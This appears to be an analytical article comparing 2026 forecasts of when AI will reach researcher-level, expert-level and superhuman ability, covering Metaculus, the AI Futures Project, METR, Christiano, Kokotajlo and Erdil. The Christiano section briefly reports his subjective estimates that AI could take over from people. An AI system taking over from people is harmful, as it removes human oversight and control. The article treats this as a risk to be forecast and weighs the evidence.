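In July 2026, about 1,800 forecasters on the public forecasting site Metaculus put the arrival of "weakly general" AI in August 2028. To qualify, a system must do well on a conversation test, a language-reasoning test and a college entrance exam, and learn an old video game. On a separate Metaculus question, about 1,900 forecasters put the first "general" AI in October 2032. That system must pass a much harder conversation test and, among other things, assemble a model car from its instructions. According to Sarma and colleagues, the predicted wait for thresholds of this kind has shrunk from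 around 50 years to around five, even for thresholds that include robotics.

### The AI Futures Project

The biggest change came after METR's November report that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Five days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) presented the AI Futures Project's new forecasts, which use two milestones. A *Superhuman AI Researcher* (SAR) exists when a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human researchers working without AI. A *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work.

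The authors all now expect a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, and their odds of a top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. thezvi reports that Eli Lifland's median for a SAR was previously around 2030.

The SAR is easier to meet than it sounds. It compares machines working alone with people working without them, so a company could meet it and still find its human researchers useful.

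Lifland and colleagues tried several ways of extending the trends.

| Method | Date for the SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent gain in *research taste* (skill at choosing what to try) | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' own reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing benefit to research from each further gain in test scores | July or December 2027 |
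| Use the group's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The dates are close together, but the methods rely heavily on the same facts about one company, many of which outsiders can't check. If METR's estimate is too high, several rows are wrong for the same reason.

The last row also has the weakness of relying on the extreme end of a model that had just failed a test. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November, the figure Lifland and colleagues derive from METR's report. They got February 2027 by keeping only the few runs in which this happened, which is a legitimate way to use new evidence. When they also required the runs to show only a 1.2-fold effect in May, the SAR came later.

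The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts later and then earlier again. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, had AI automating coding and then AI research by 2027. By December, the group's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. The Croatian news site tportal, in *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?*, relays a Guardian report that the new date for superintelligence was about 2034. In the spring, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

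The group deserves credit for publishing its changes of mind in both directions, but a forecast that moves by about six years in eleven months can easily move again. thezvi complains that people who changed their dates because of METR should have done so months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described much the same acceleration. He puts the probability of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

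### Christiano, Kokotajlo and Erdil

Paul Christiano, who argued for a slow takeoff in 2018, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November that there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). By superintelligence he meant systems much better than humans at almost everything. In the same interview he put the risk that AI takes over from people within a year nearer to 10% than to 1%. In his lectures that month, which he published in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he compared the chance of a takeover to a coin flip if people built AI in the fastest and easiest way.

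The three figures describe different events under different conditions, so they do not conflict. Christiano says that no quantitative model supports such numbers and that any figure for takeover is a subjective opinion. Mother Jones reports that even most people who worry about extreme risks think they are a few years away rather than a few months.

Later in November, Kokotajlo debated Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, writes that they mainly disagree about the chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts it above 50% and Erdil at around 20%. In the debate, Erdil says 10–20% over the next three years, to late 2029, so his odds for the shorter period are probably a little lower than Patel's summary suggests. His median date for full automation is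 2040.

Early in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. But in November, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that he expected AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly by 2027.

| Forecaster | When, in 2026 | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May | Better than the 90th-percentile professional in all mainly non-physical occupations | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
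| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May | The same | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus | July | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July | First "general" AI, including a robotics task | October 2032 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November | SAR | 2027, without a slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | November | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Christiano, to Patel | November | Much better than humans at almost everything | About 1 in 3 within a year, without a slowdown |
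| Kokotajlo, to Patel | November | Intelligence explosion, with AI better than any expert | Above 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil, to Patel | November | The same | About 20% before 2029 |

### Different definitions or different beliefs?

Some of this spread comes from differences in definition. The two Metaculus questions give the clearest measure of this effect, because similar crowds answered them on the same site at the same time. The forecast for the harder definition is about four years later.

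Definitions can't explain the much larger gap between the forecasts of the AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts. The Project's TED-AI has to beat top experts, while the Institute's AGI only has to beat a professional at the 90th percentile, yet the Institute's experts gave the later date. Waiting for most of a panel to agree that AGI has arrived might add a few years, but not twenty.

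Some of that gap is due to timing. The Institute's experts answered about half a year before METR's report, and Lifland's median moved by about three years when the report came out. The experts might give earlier dates if asked today, but they would have to move much further than Lifland did to agree with him.

The November forecasts cover nearly the same events, and nearly the same evidence was available for each, so their differences mostly reflect real disagreement. Spread evenly, Erdil's 10–20% over three years is about 3–7% a year. Christiano's one in three for a single year is five to ten times as high. Sarma and colleagues found more generally that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

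Erdil traces his disagreement with both Kokotajlo and Christiano to the *software-only singularity*, the idea that AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed data from the outside world could keep finding improvements fast enough to fit, say, ten years of progress into six months. In the model of research and diminishing returns, this requires $a$ to stay above $b$ through many doublings of software, with enough chips to run the experiments. Erdil doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence in that. Kokotajlo thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, that progress will then probably accelerate a lot, and that today's weaknesses, such as the need for huge amounts of data, will soon disappear.

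AI companies' own figures on the pace of progress differ. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI, using a measure similar to METR's main public one, found only a small increase in how fast its models were improving. Ramez Naam argues that the forecasts rely too much on tests with clear answers. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* finds that between June and October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied. If tests with clear answers are a poor guide to research, the earliest dates in the table are too early under any definition.

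Kokotajlo and Erdil both made checkable predictions for 2027. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any game on the video-game store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.
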